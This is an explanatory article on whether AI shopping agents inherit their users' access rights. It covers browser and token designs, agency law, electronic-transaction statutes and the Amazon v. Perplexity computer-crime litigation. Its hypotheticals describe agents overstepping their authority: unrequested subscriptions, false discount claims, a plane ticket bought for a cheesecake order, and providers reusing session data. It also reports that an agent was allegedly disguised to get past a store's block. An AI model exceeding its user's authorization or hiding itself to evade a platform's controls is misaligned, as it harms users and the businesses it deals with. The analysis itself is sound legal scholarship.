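# Do AI agents inherit the access rights of the people they act for?

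## How an agent comes to use a person's access

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks for someone on websites, apps or files. While a chatbot can tell a traveller which flights leave on Friday, an agent can also open the airline's site, choose a flight, fill in the traveller's name and pay. To do so, it has to use services that airlines, shops and banks built for human customers, including password-protected accounts, subscriptions in one person's name, and free allowances based on what one person is likely to read or click. It is unsettled whether a person's permission to use these services extends to their agent, and in 2025 and 2026 shops, software companies and courts began to give conflicting answers.

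Suppose a shopper has an account at an online store, with her address and a bank card on file. She tells an agent to reorder the black printer ink she bought last time. The agent looks up the old order, checks that the cartridge is in stock, puts it in the cart and pays with the saved card. She could have done all of this herself, and nobody would have questioned her right to do it.

The shopper is the user, the store is the platform, and the company that makes or runs the agent, such as Perplexity or OpenAI, is the provider. When the shopper opened her account, she accepted the store's terms of service, a contract that lets her shop there and sets rules for how she does so. She has a second contract with the provider, which runs the agent for her. The provider often has no agreement with the store. It never asked the store for an account, and its agent visits only because one of the store's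 customers sent it.

In *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of the relationship between account holders, AI agents and platforms, Zhang and Xu (2026) call such an agent an "account-level" operator. All its authority comes from the account holder, so it is neither an ordinary user nor a business partner of the platform. They point out that for most of the internet's history, the account holder was also the person operating the account. The rules on who may use a service therefore usually leave open whether the account holder must operate the account personally.

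### Why the question became practical

Until recently the gap hardly mattered, because agents were too unreliable to shop for people. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) dates the change in reliability to late 2025 and argues that the main obstacle now is that other companies may not give agents access.

ChatGPT's access to websites expanded quickly in 2026. In July its "cloud browser", which runs on OpenAI's computers, worked only on public pages and stopped at any page that required a login or a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By August it could sign in to websites, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. In October ChatGPT became able to send messages, fill in forms and download files in tabs that the user already has open in Chrome, according to Rijo's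 *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026).

It is harder to tell how many people let an agent handle a whole purchase. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but that figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT for anything. The headline figure in PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026) includes people who only want advice. A closer measure is an Accenture finding, reported in June by Hale (2026) in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, that one consumer in ten trusts an agent to complete a transaction without asking first. People who trust an agent to buy may still not let it do so, and Cawley (2026), in *New study reveals how AI is reshaping how people shop online*, reported that agents were not yet increasing purchases. Stores have still had to decide which agents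 to allow. Amazon blocks outside agents, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found that other retailers set different limits.

### The user's own browser

The agent can work inside a browser on the shopper's computer, where she has already logged in. The best public description of this is in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for a digital-rights group and its allies in support of Perplexity. The brief describes Perplexity's browser, Comet, and its built-in agent, the Assistant.

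When the shopper logs in, the store sends her browser a cookie, a string of characters unique to her. Like Chrome and Firefox, the browser keeps the cookie on her device and sends it back on every later visit, so the store recognizes her without a password. When she asks for ink, the Assistant reads the page already loaded in the browser and sends her instruction, with some information about the page, to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step and send it back, and the Assistant carries it out in the browser. Her password stays on her device, and only the browser contacts the store. The brief is partisan, but the appeals court that heard the case relied on its account of how the system works. EFF, the digital-rights group, quotes the judges as finding that it "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

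OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a variant in which the user and ChatGPT share a browser window, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. Pattison and colleagues also list browser plug-ins and users who give their cookies directly to an agent.

All this looks like the shopper to the store, because the request comes from her usual device and carries her cookie. A paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes such an agent's actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*). Stores used to catch bots by how they scrolled and moved the mouse, but Pattison and colleagues note that agents can avoid those patterns.

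### A browser on the provider's servers

The agent can also work while the shopper's laptop is closed. According to a later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser opens the store's site on a remote computer and does not use the accounts she is signed in to on her own, so she has to log in again. According to MacStories, another AI model first checks the login page for signs of fraud, and ChatGPT pauses. She types her password into a form that feeds the remote browser directly, so the model running the task never sees it. OpenAI does not keep the password, but it does keep the cookie that the store issues when she logs in. As long as that cookie works, the agent can return to the store for more ink without her.

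The store now has more information about who is connecting. The connection comes from somewhere other than her home, and websites treat it as a sign-in from a new device, according to Buzz Manchester, a local news site and a thin source for a technical point. OpenAI also adds a cryptographic signature to each request so that a website can check that it came from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives site owners the instructions. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, uses the label "intermediary" for bots that end users can steer, and its *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives the related ChatGPT agent that label.

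The store can use the signature to identify whose software is sending the request, and the cookie to identify whose account it is using. It has no proof that the shopper asked for ink. If the provider doesn't sign its requests, the store sees only the cookie, coming from a machine it doesn't recognize.

### A token from the store

In the third arrangement, the store gives the agent access through an interface meant for programs. The agent sends the shopper to the store's login page, which shows her what the provider is asking for, such as permission to read past orders and place new ones. If she agrees, the store issues a token, a piece of data that represents her consent, and the agent sends it with each request. She doesn't give the provider her password. The store can limit the token to reordering and can cancel it later. South describes this consent procedure, which follows a standard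 called OAuth, as the main way for agents to connect to people's email, social media and financial data.

Here the store sees a program it has admitted, linked to one customer and to a list of permitted actions. But South warns that many systems log an agent's request as if the user had made it, unless the token names both the user and the agent.

The shopper can use this method only if the store builds it, whereas she and the provider can use either kind of browser without asking the store. Some newer designs fall in between. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes websites that offer ready-made tools to an agent after the user has signed in by hand.

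### Getting in and having permission

Notebookcheck observes that a stored cookie of this kind is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. The store's server checks the cookie and opens the account, even if the cookie was copied by a thief. For this reason, security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do a particular thing for a particular person at that time. The cookie identifies the account but not who is using it, and it doesn't establish what that party is permitted to do.

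A store might also have no rule against agents and still block the ink order with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. OpenAI tells users to expect this. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which someone soon finds a way around each new barrier. Being ahead in that race takes skill, but it isn't evidence of a right to enter or to exclude.

An agent's permission is also limited both by what the user authorized and by what she may do herself. If the shopper asks for one cartridge and the agent signs her up for monthly deliveries, it has exceeded what she authorized, although she could have subscribed herself. If it claims a student discount and she is not a student, it has claimed something she has no right to. If agents simply inherited their users' rights, the discount claim would still be ruled out, but the subscription would be allowed. Delegation is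 narrower, because the user authorizes the agent to exercise only some of her permissions, within limits, and can withdraw that authority. Zhang and Xu add that the account must remain hers throughout, and that she delegates only the manner of using a right she already holds. Pattison and colleagues propose changing the rules so that people are ordinarily free to delegate in this way, with a strong presumption against blocking.

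### Where permission comes from

The shopper's freedom to buy ink rests on several supports, and they can give way separately.

Law sets the outer limits. In the United States, for example, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization. Legislators can also create rights that a store may not remove. Within those limits, the store can use its terms of service, which are a contract, to restrict automation or account sharing even where no statute does. The store's product photographs and descriptions may also be under copyright. A licence is an owner's permission to use something, often for one person or one purpose, so a shopper's licence to view this material might not cover an agent that sends screenshots to a provider's servers.

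Where there are no written rules, custom determines what access is acceptable. For example, stores don't object when a customer's son clicks "buy" for her. The best-known custom for automated visitors involves robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks programs to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues report that most of the older data-gathering programs followed these requests, while some early AI agents did not.

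An order can be sound on one of these grounds and doubtful on another. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US appeals court found in August 2026 that Perplexity had probably not broken the CFAA, but left open whether Amazon could sue over its terms of service (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

### Four questions about one cartridge

Whether the agent may place the order depends on four things:

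1. Who is acting: the shopper, the agent or the provider?
2. Can she exercise this permission through someone or something else?
3. Does automation change the terms on which the store gave it?
4. Must the agent say what it is?

Who counts as visiting a store may depend on where the agent runs, which the shopper may not know. If the agent buys ink through the shopper's own browser, the appeals court treats her as the visitor under the CFAA. The answer may change if the agent runs on its provider's servers, because the judges left room for a different result when a provider's machines contact the store directly.

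A store has little reason to care if a customer's agent uses her account to buy ink, because it still gets paid. It might object to a friend using the account, since the friend could have been a paying customer, but Pattison and colleagues observe that the store doesn't lose a potential customer when an agent uses it. If the store then invites her to review the cartridge, the agent can log in and post five stars just as easily, but the store asked for the opinion of someone who had used the ink.

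One order a month doesn't burden a store's servers, but the shopper could also tell the agent to check the price every minute and buy when it drops. She could have made any one of these visits by hand, but the store never planned for so many. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request may cause twenty times the traffic of a human visitor. The platforms have an interest in reporting a high figure, but even a fraction of that traffic would matter to a small store. Zhang and Xu add that the store may also lose revenue less visibly, because the agent may skip the advertising it sells.

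Amazon complained that the Assistant shopped without identifying itself as an AI agent. Pattison and colleagues, who favour broad access, agree that agents should identify themselves, because a store can't honour a delegation unless it can recognize it. But disclosure also makes it easier for a store that wants no outside agents to block them.

The ink order can therefore do well on three counts and badly on the fourth. An agent in the shopper's own browser may be just her way of shopping, and the purchase may be one that anyone could make for her at no extra cost to the store, but the agent may still break a rule that agents must disclose that they are agents. If the agent instead runs on the provider's servers and signs every request, the disclosure problem is largely solved, but it becomes easier to treat the provider, rather than the shopper, as the visitor.

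## Tool, representative or separate visitor

Whether the store's visitor is the shopper or the provider depends on how one classifies the agent. It could be a tool, like the browser she uses. It could be a representative, like an employee she sends with a shopping list. Or the agent and the company that runs it could be a separate visitor that needs the store's permission, no matter what the shopper has agreed to.

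If the agent is a tool, the shopper is visiting the store herself with more capable software. She needs no permission beyond the one she has, so no rights have to pass to the agent. The store can still make rules about tools, just as a museum that admits everyone can ban tripods. A visitor who sets up a tripod breaks the museum's rule, but she was still allowed to enter the building.

A representative receives authority from the shopper. An employee she sends to buy ink may spend her money on ink but not on his lunch, and he has to stop if she cancels the errand. The store is still dealing with her through him, but it may want her to do certain things in person.

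A provider treated as a separate visitor inherits none of the user's access rights. Even if a shopper lets the provider handle her account, it still needs the store's permission. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) describes this view as treating the provider like a friend who goes shopping for the user and must have his own permission. But such a friend could equally be her representative, so the analogy doesn't settle which description fits.

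A court may classify the agent differently for different purposes. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeals court treated the agent as a tool only when deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers.

### The argument for inheritance

The case for letting an agent use its user's permissions runs as follows:

1. The user is entitled to do something on a platform.
2. Doing it through a delegate makes no new claim on the platform.
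3. Nothing in her permission requires her to do it personally.
4. So the agent may do it for her.

The user's entitlement can be described broadly or narrowly, even though it looks like the safest premise because the store is happy to sell her ink. If she may buy ink, the agent is doing something she may do, but if she may only use the website by hand, she never had a permission that an agent could exercise. For Zhang and Xu, the real dispute is over who gets to choose between these descriptions. Anyone who starts from one of them, including a store that starts from the narrow one, has assumed the answer.

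Pattison and colleagues draw on medical ethics to support the premise that a delegate makes no new claim. When a patient cannot decide for herself, a surrogate exercises her authority and claims none of his own, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. The comparison fits a user who can't operate the site unaided much better than it fits the shopper, who can still press the button herself if the store blocks her agent.

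Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, also limits who can use a shared password. He proposes that when a computer's owner gives someone an account, only the account holder and people acting as her agents may use it. If she could pass her access on to anyone, the owner couldn't control who gets in. Kerr once gave his assistant the password to a Gmail account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and he writes of that visit, "Legally speaking, she was me." He contrasts her with Brian Rich, who paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for the customer's login and used it to get financial information for himself. Rich had a working password and the employee's consent, but he wasn't acting for the customer.

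Under Kerr's rule, then, a delegate claims no new right of access as long as it acts for the account holder. But Zhang and Xu note that automated use can weaken the signals a platform relies on to detect fraud, expose other people's data, and leave people unsure whether they are dealing with a human. These risks are reasons to regulate agents even when they do what their users ask.

Some acts can't be delegated. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the general rule that an agent who performs such an act has not performed it for the principal, the person the agent acts for. But people may usually empower others to act for them, so a permission that doesn't mention delegates gives some support to the view that AI agents inherit access rights. A platform could answer that it wrote its rules before AI agents existed and didn't agree to admit them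 merely by failing to mention them.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the shopper may use an agent, not that the store must serve it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an agent instructed to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than four dollars each. It can't complete the task without the seller's cooperation. To show that the store may not block the agent, the argument needs a further premise about what platforms owe their users.

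### What agency law contributes

The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of the common law on acting for others. US courts often rely on it, though it isn't legislation. Under its definition, agency begins when a principal asks another person to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, classify AI agents as tools because software can't agree to anything. They add that agency law disciplines human agents through lawsuits, lost pay and damages, which don't deter a program. Wu quotes the Restatement's commentary, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This is the current rule, though Powell expects truly autonomous systems to put it under strain.

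A provider, unlike its software, is a legal person and can agree to act for the shopper. Wu therefore treats the provider as the one that holds the delegated authority and can exceed it. It is less clear that providers have agreed to this role. Desai and Riedl expect them to offer agents under terms of service that disclaim perfect operation, as other software companies do. Still, a company whose servers choose a cartridge, fill in an address and place the order is closer to being its customer's secretary than the maker of a word processor is.

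If the provider is a representative, the Restatement sets fairly detailed limits. A representative has actual authority to act when it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The choice was probably within the assistant's authority, because the document was urgent and nobody had said how to send it. They also cite a hypothetical AI agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. No assistant could reasonably believe that the user wanted the ticket, even though it might help with the cake.

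This standard can allow sensible substitutions in the ink order. If the usual cartridge is out of stock, an agent may well have authority to buy the same ink in a two-pack. The shopper can end that authority by telling the provider to stop. The store's cookie may keep working after that, but a provider that used it would no longer be acting for her.

A human agent may delegate part of the job to a subagent only if authorized to, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. This rule would matter if the shopper's provider passed her order to another company's agent. Her consent to the first company's access would not automatically cover the second company's.

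The duty of loyalty is broader. According to the American Law Institute, an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. It may not take a material benefit from a third party for its work or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. The principal can consent to otherwise disloyal conduct, but only for specific acts or types of transaction, and only if the agent deals fairly and discloses the important facts. A sentence deep in a provider's terms of service might not meet that standard.

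These rules protect the shopper more than the store. Agency law requires some disclosure to third parties. An agent who conceals that it is working for someone else becomes a party to the contract, because the seller had no chance to judge whether the real buyer could pay. In the ink order, the store knows the principal, whose name and bank card are on the account, but it may not know that an agent is involved. The traditional disclosure rule does little for a store that objects to this.

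### Electronic agents and the power to bind

The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a US federal law on electronic transactions, uses the term "electronic agent" for a computer program or other automated means that initiates an action, or responds to electronic records, without an individual reviewing that step at the time. Its definition of a "person" includes companies, trusts and other legal entities, but it doesn't mention programs.

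The corresponding state law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's overview, reports that every state except New York has adopted it. UETA treats an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and that person is generally responsible for the results. The model law dates from 1999, when such programs followed preset instructions. Its drafters foresaw that software might learn and act autonomously, and they left courts free to reconsider the definition if it did.

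Under both statutes, a contract isn't invalid merely because software made it. E-SIGN also requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person who is to be bound. If the shopper tells her agent to buy a cartridge and it does, she can't refuse to pay on the grounds that she never pressed the button. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that UETA applies to AI agents that make purchases, and notes that these agents can make mistakes, which raises the question of who is responsible.

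Power to make a contract is separate from permission to enter, so a law that lets an agent buy ink for a shopper does not necessarily let the agent into the store. Someone with a power of attorney can sign a lease for a friend, but no landlord has to show him the flat. Conversely, a customer who slips in through the staff entrance and pays at the till has still bought the ink, even though he had no permission to come in that way.

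Under another provision of E-SIGN (U.S. Code, 2011), nobody outside government has to agree to use or accept electronic records or signatures. A store that may refuse to trade electronically at all can hardly have a duty under the same statute to trade with software, so any such duty would have to come from another source.

### The objection about human stand-ins

Pattison and colleagues propose a presumption against blocking that would supply the missing premise. They call the rule behind it the delegation principle, and they limit it to authenticated agents acting for a user who is herself entitled to the service. They also consider the objection that if platforms may forbid a subscriber to send another person in her place, they may also forbid her to send software.

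Their reply is that a friend who borrows a newspaper login gets a private benefit and might otherwise have paid for a subscription, while software gets no such benefit and would never have subscribed. On this view, the agent is like a browser, and a platform shouldn't be able to choose a user's browser for her.

The reply is right about software, but a provider runs the software and can profit from the session in several ways, which don't all raise the same problem. A monthly fee from the user is harmless here, since a human assistant also draws a salary. If an ink manufacturer pays the provider a commission for steering shoppers toward its cartridges, the shopper can object that the provider isn't serving her interests, but the store may not care which brand she buys.

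A newspaper has more to lose if an agent reads an article through a subscriber's account and the provider keeps the text to answer questions from people who don't subscribe. The provider might otherwise have paid for that text. Pattison and colleagues themselves report that publishers sell AI companies licences to material that chatbots use in their answers. A provider that takes the same material through subscribers' accounts is a lost customer after all, and the provider's position begins to resemble Brian Rich's.

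Pattison and colleagues limit delegation to purposes the user has set, so an agent that collects training data for its provider while doing a task for the user has exceeded its authority. That rule protects platforms only if someone can check whether agents follow it. A newspaper can see which pages an agent opened, but not what the provider did with them afterwards.

The reply about private benefit also has a problem when the stand-in is human. If private gain were the only reason to exclude stand-ins, platforms would have no reason to exclude a helper who gains nothing. Many people would welcome that result. In a computer-crime case about former employees who got into their old employer's data, US judges took care to distinguish them from a spouse who logs in to someone's email to print a boarding pass. Writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr thought the judges had not explained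 the difference very well. But platforms have other reasons to want the named person, which the reply doesn't cover. A bank may need to know who approved a transfer, and a dating site may want its members to write their own messages.

The browser comparison also fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. A browser has no duty of loyalty to its user and doesn't have to show whose authority it acts on, but Pattison and colleagues would require both of agents. They defend access by calling the agent a tool, yet they would regulate it as a representative, which better describes software that makes choices.

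### Wu's errand test

Wu would make the distinction depend on whom the agent is acting for. If the agent follows its user's directions, courts should presume that the provider inherits the user's authorization. The platform could rebut the presumption by identifying a particular access that served the provider's own purposes. It wouldn't matter whether the agent ran on the user's laptop or on the provider's servers.

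Wu bases the case for a presumption first on agency law and on Kerr's view that an account gives rights to the account holder and her agents. Wu adds that a person who may enter doesn't lose her permission by choosing the wrong instrument. Wu also argues from fairness. Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, people should be able to tell in advance whether an ordinary purchase is a crime, and they can't if the answer depends on where the agent runs.

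The exception rests on an old rule that an employer is liable for what an employee does on the employer's business, but not for what the employee does on a "frolic" of his own. Kerr gives a similar example about entering a home. A business owner gave an employee his house key so that the employee could feed the pets. When the employee later used the key for another reason, a court held that he had trespassed.

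Wu thinks the presumption would hold on the facts in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The trial court found that Perplexity's Assistant sent session data to the company's servers to carry out users' requests, and the record didn't suggest that Perplexity used the access for projects of its own. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent to get around a block, but Wu would reach the same result because the disguise only let the agent keep shopping for its users. A provider could therefore pass the errand test while hiding its agent from the store.

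This is a better test than the location of a server, which a company can change without affecting anything the user or the store cares about. It is harder to apply when one visit serves two purposes. Suppose the agent buys the ink and the provider also copies the prices on each page into a database that it sells to other retailers. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope of employment only when his independent course of conduct isn't meant to serve the employer at all. The ink order serves the shopper, so the frolic rule alone wouldn't exclude the copying. Wu's wording is stricter and excludes any use of the session beyond what is instrumental to the user's command.

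That stricter wording creates a new problem. The agent had to open those pages to buy the ink, and the provider misused them only afterwards. If later misuse can make the visit unauthorized, permission to enter depends on the purpose of the visit. But Wu relies on *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court declined to read the statute that way. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to run the search. Wu could answer that the sergeant had access of his own, while the provider has only the user's and loses it when it stops acting for her. The example of the employee with the house key supports that answer, if a court accepts the comparison.

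Wu writes that a user who asks for a purchase doesn't, "without more", agree to let the provider use her credentials for its commercial projects. The provider could ask her to agree. If she gave informed consent to the price database, the provider would no longer be disloyal to her, but the store would have the same grievance as before. Because loyalty is a duty to the user, a court can't rely on it alone to decide what the store has permitted.

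Wu acknowledges that the platform never sees the user's instruction. For proof, the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence during a lawsuit. Amazon can afford discovery, but a small shop probably can't. Wu also supports the presumption with OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. These rules are some evidence of how the model should behave during a task, but they don't show what a company does with the data later.

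Privacy law offers a stricter alternative. Under a California statute on recorded communications, one court treated a vendor as an "extension" of its client because the vendor didn't use the recordings for itself. Wu cites this as a model but notes that other courts prefer a "capability test", which depends on whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes. A platform could prove that capability more easily than actual use. The test would also exclude many honest providers, since a company that runs an agent on its own servers can often reuse the data that passes through them.

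### Six permissions

An online store order is the easiest case for letting an agent inherit its user's access rights. The store needs payment and an address, and the shopper can supply both through an employee or a program instead of ordering in person. If the store limits sales to one ink cartridge per customer, though, she is still allowed only one, even if she sends three agents.

A library cardholder can have an AI agent reserve a novel or renew a loan, as she might ask a relative to do. Electronic books need more care because the agent may open them on its provider's servers. The agent is acting for the cardholder when it finds a passage for her, but if the provider keeps the book to answer other people's questions, it is in effect borrowing the book for itself without a library card.

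A gym member can have an agent book her a place in a class, but she can't give someone else her right to use the gym. A friend who went in her place would get a free workout that the gym would rather sell him, which is the private benefit that Pattison and colleagues describe. The gym might still object to booking agents if they took every place in the first second, because people who book by hand would never get in, even though each member would be using her own entitlement.

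Examiners want to measure a candidate's own performance. She may send an agent to register and pay the fee, but if it answers the questions, her certificate is false. Calling the agent a tool does not justify this, since examiners also ban tools such as calculators from some papers.

Whether a person can delegate a vote depends on the kind of vote. The American Law Institute recognizes that a shareholder can give a proxy the power to vote her shares, and can make that power irrevocable where legislation allows. Where election law requires a citizen to cast her own ballot, an agent can explain the candidates to her but can't vote for her, even if it would choose the candidate she prefers.

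An online support group is a harder case because the permission involves other people's trust. Pattison and colleagues accept that such groups may exclude agents, but only as an exception that needs concrete justification. A member might ask her agent to sit in on a meeting she has to miss and send her a summary. She was entitled to hear everything said there, but the others agreed to speak in front of her, and she can't consent on their behalf to putting their words on a provider's servers. If she attends herself and uses the same agent to help her word a painful message, the group has much less reason to object.

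## Whose access it is under computer-crime law

An online store that wants to keep out an AI agent's provider can accuse the provider of illegally accessing the store's computers. Amazon accused Perplexity of this, so US courts had to decide who had accessed Amazon's store when Perplexity's Assistant shopped there for a customer.

Amazon relied on the CFAA. Congress passed the law in 1986 to deal with hackers. It is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets the owner of a computer sue an intruder. As Cooley sets out, the owner must show that the defendant:

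1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had;
3. obtained information by doing so;
4. obtained it from a "protected computer"; and
5. caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Since 1996, the term "protected computer" has covered any computer used in interstate commerce (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026). An online store's servers easily qualify. The hard questions in the Amazon case were about access and authorization.

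A court examines whether whoever accessed a computer was authorized to do so. In the ink order, if the shopper accessed the store's servers, the court asks whether she was allowed to, and she has an account. If the provider accessed them, the court asks whether the provider was allowed to, and the store may have told it to stay away. Before AI agents, judges rarely had to decide who had accessed a computer because, as Wu notes, the parties nearly always agreed on that and disputed authorization.

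California's parallel law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Its definition of access is wider than the federal one and includes causing input to a computer's memory or processing functions.

### The cases before Perplexity

The precedent that most helped Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and Facebook, which stored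 that data on its servers. It found that the users' consent wasn't enough after Facebook revoked its permission.

The judges compared this to a safe deposit box. A woman can lend a friend the key to her box, but if he brings a shotgun to the bank, the bank can throw him out and ban him from returning. By the same reasoning, a shopper can let a provider into her account, but she can't overrule the store if it bans the provider. Wu cites a survey by Andrew Sellars, which found that courts dealing with shared logins had tended to put the website's permission ahead of the account holder's, without much discussion.

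*Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of the police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money, gave providers a better argument. Under the Supreme Court's reading, a person either may or may not enter a system or a particular part of it. Someone who may enter doesn't lose authorization by doing so for a reason the owner forbids. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers such as passwords can limit authorization or whether contracts and policies can too. Stores often put their rules against agents in contracts, so the answer could determine whether an agent that breaks those rules is accessing a store's system without authorization.

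In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the data company hiQ had collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view. The Ninth Circuit concluded, at a preliminary stage, that this was probably not access without authorization. An agent that looks up the price of a cartridge on a public page can rely on *hiQ*, but the case is much less help to one that opens the shopper's past orders, which are behind a login. Despite that ruling, the trial court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against the company, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

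*Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) comes closest to the idea that a helper inherits its customer's access. Rimini sold technical support to companies that had licensed Oracle's software. It downloaded Oracle's support materials for those customers with automated tools, which Oracle's terms of use prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that taking data by a forbidden method doesn't violate California's computer-crime law if the taking itself is generally permitted. Wu points out that Rimini's permission came from the licensees it worked for. If a licensee's contractor may use a robot that Oracle has banned, a shopper's provider has a fair argument that it may use one too. But *Rimini* concerned state law, and the judges left *Power Ventures* in place, distinguishing it because Rimini had permission to take the materials.

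### Amazon's complaint and the injunction

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it didn't want Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and the browser's Assistant began shopping there. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a while and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity in its complaint of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

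Much of the dispute was over the "user-agent string", a line of text that browsers send to websites to identify the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal that the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted one, and acknowledged that it would use it to block the Assistant. Perplexity said Amazon was really protecting its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in the store.

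According to the court record, Comet's Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers. The servers choose the next step, but only the user's browser contacts the store.

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out until the case was decided. It had to show that it would probably win, that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured it. Judge Maxine Chesney granted the order on March 9, 2026. She thought the question was close, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), but she found that the Assistant had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission and without Amazon's, which was enough under *Power Ventures*.

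Chesney's reasoning treated Perplexity as the visitor, which Perplexity disputed. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, repeated his earlier verdict that her order was "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to this technology. That is harsh, because she had a Ninth Circuit precedent about a company, Power, that used other people's Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. But the precedent didn't explain why Power, rather than its users, had accessed Facebook, and she needed such an explanation for Perplexity.

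The injunction was due to take effect on March 17. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that two appeals judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay, suspended it before then, which let Comet's users keep shopping during the appeal.

### The arguments on appeal

*Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) describes a brief in which Amazon called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of federal and state law. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were actively involved because they directed the Assistant's steps inside password-protected accounts. Unlike a traditional browser, which displays whatever page its user asks for, the Assistant looks for things, and Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had likened it to an efficient human shopper.

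Perplexity answered that its computers had never accessed Amazon's, and that any intent to reach the checkout page was that of the user who had told the Assistant to buy something. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity favoured a comparison with Safari, Apple's browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the store.

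Both comparisons are incomplete because the agent, unlike Safari, decides which cartridge to buy and, unlike a human shopper, works through a browser on someone else's laptop.

Several outside groups filed briefs. McSherry and colleagues, writing for EFF, Mozilla and others, argued that Perplexity only helps a person use a page that her browser has already obtained. The judges found that the brief's description of Comet matched what both companies had told them.

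ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, focused more on how a win for Amazon would affect other people. It argued that such broad liability would discourage journalism and research. Reporters and academics also use software to collect information from websites whose owners may object. This is a reason to be careful about stretching a criminal law to stop a shopping tool, though it doesn't help establish who entered Amazon's servers. Trade associations for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs, which suggests that several industries expected the result to affect them.

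At the hearing in Seattle on June 11, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Brittain, in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*, reports that Tung added, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy." His analogy is close to the safe deposit example and would make the access Perplexity's. Judge John Hinderaker wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the CFAA requires. Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, reports that one panel member worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction.

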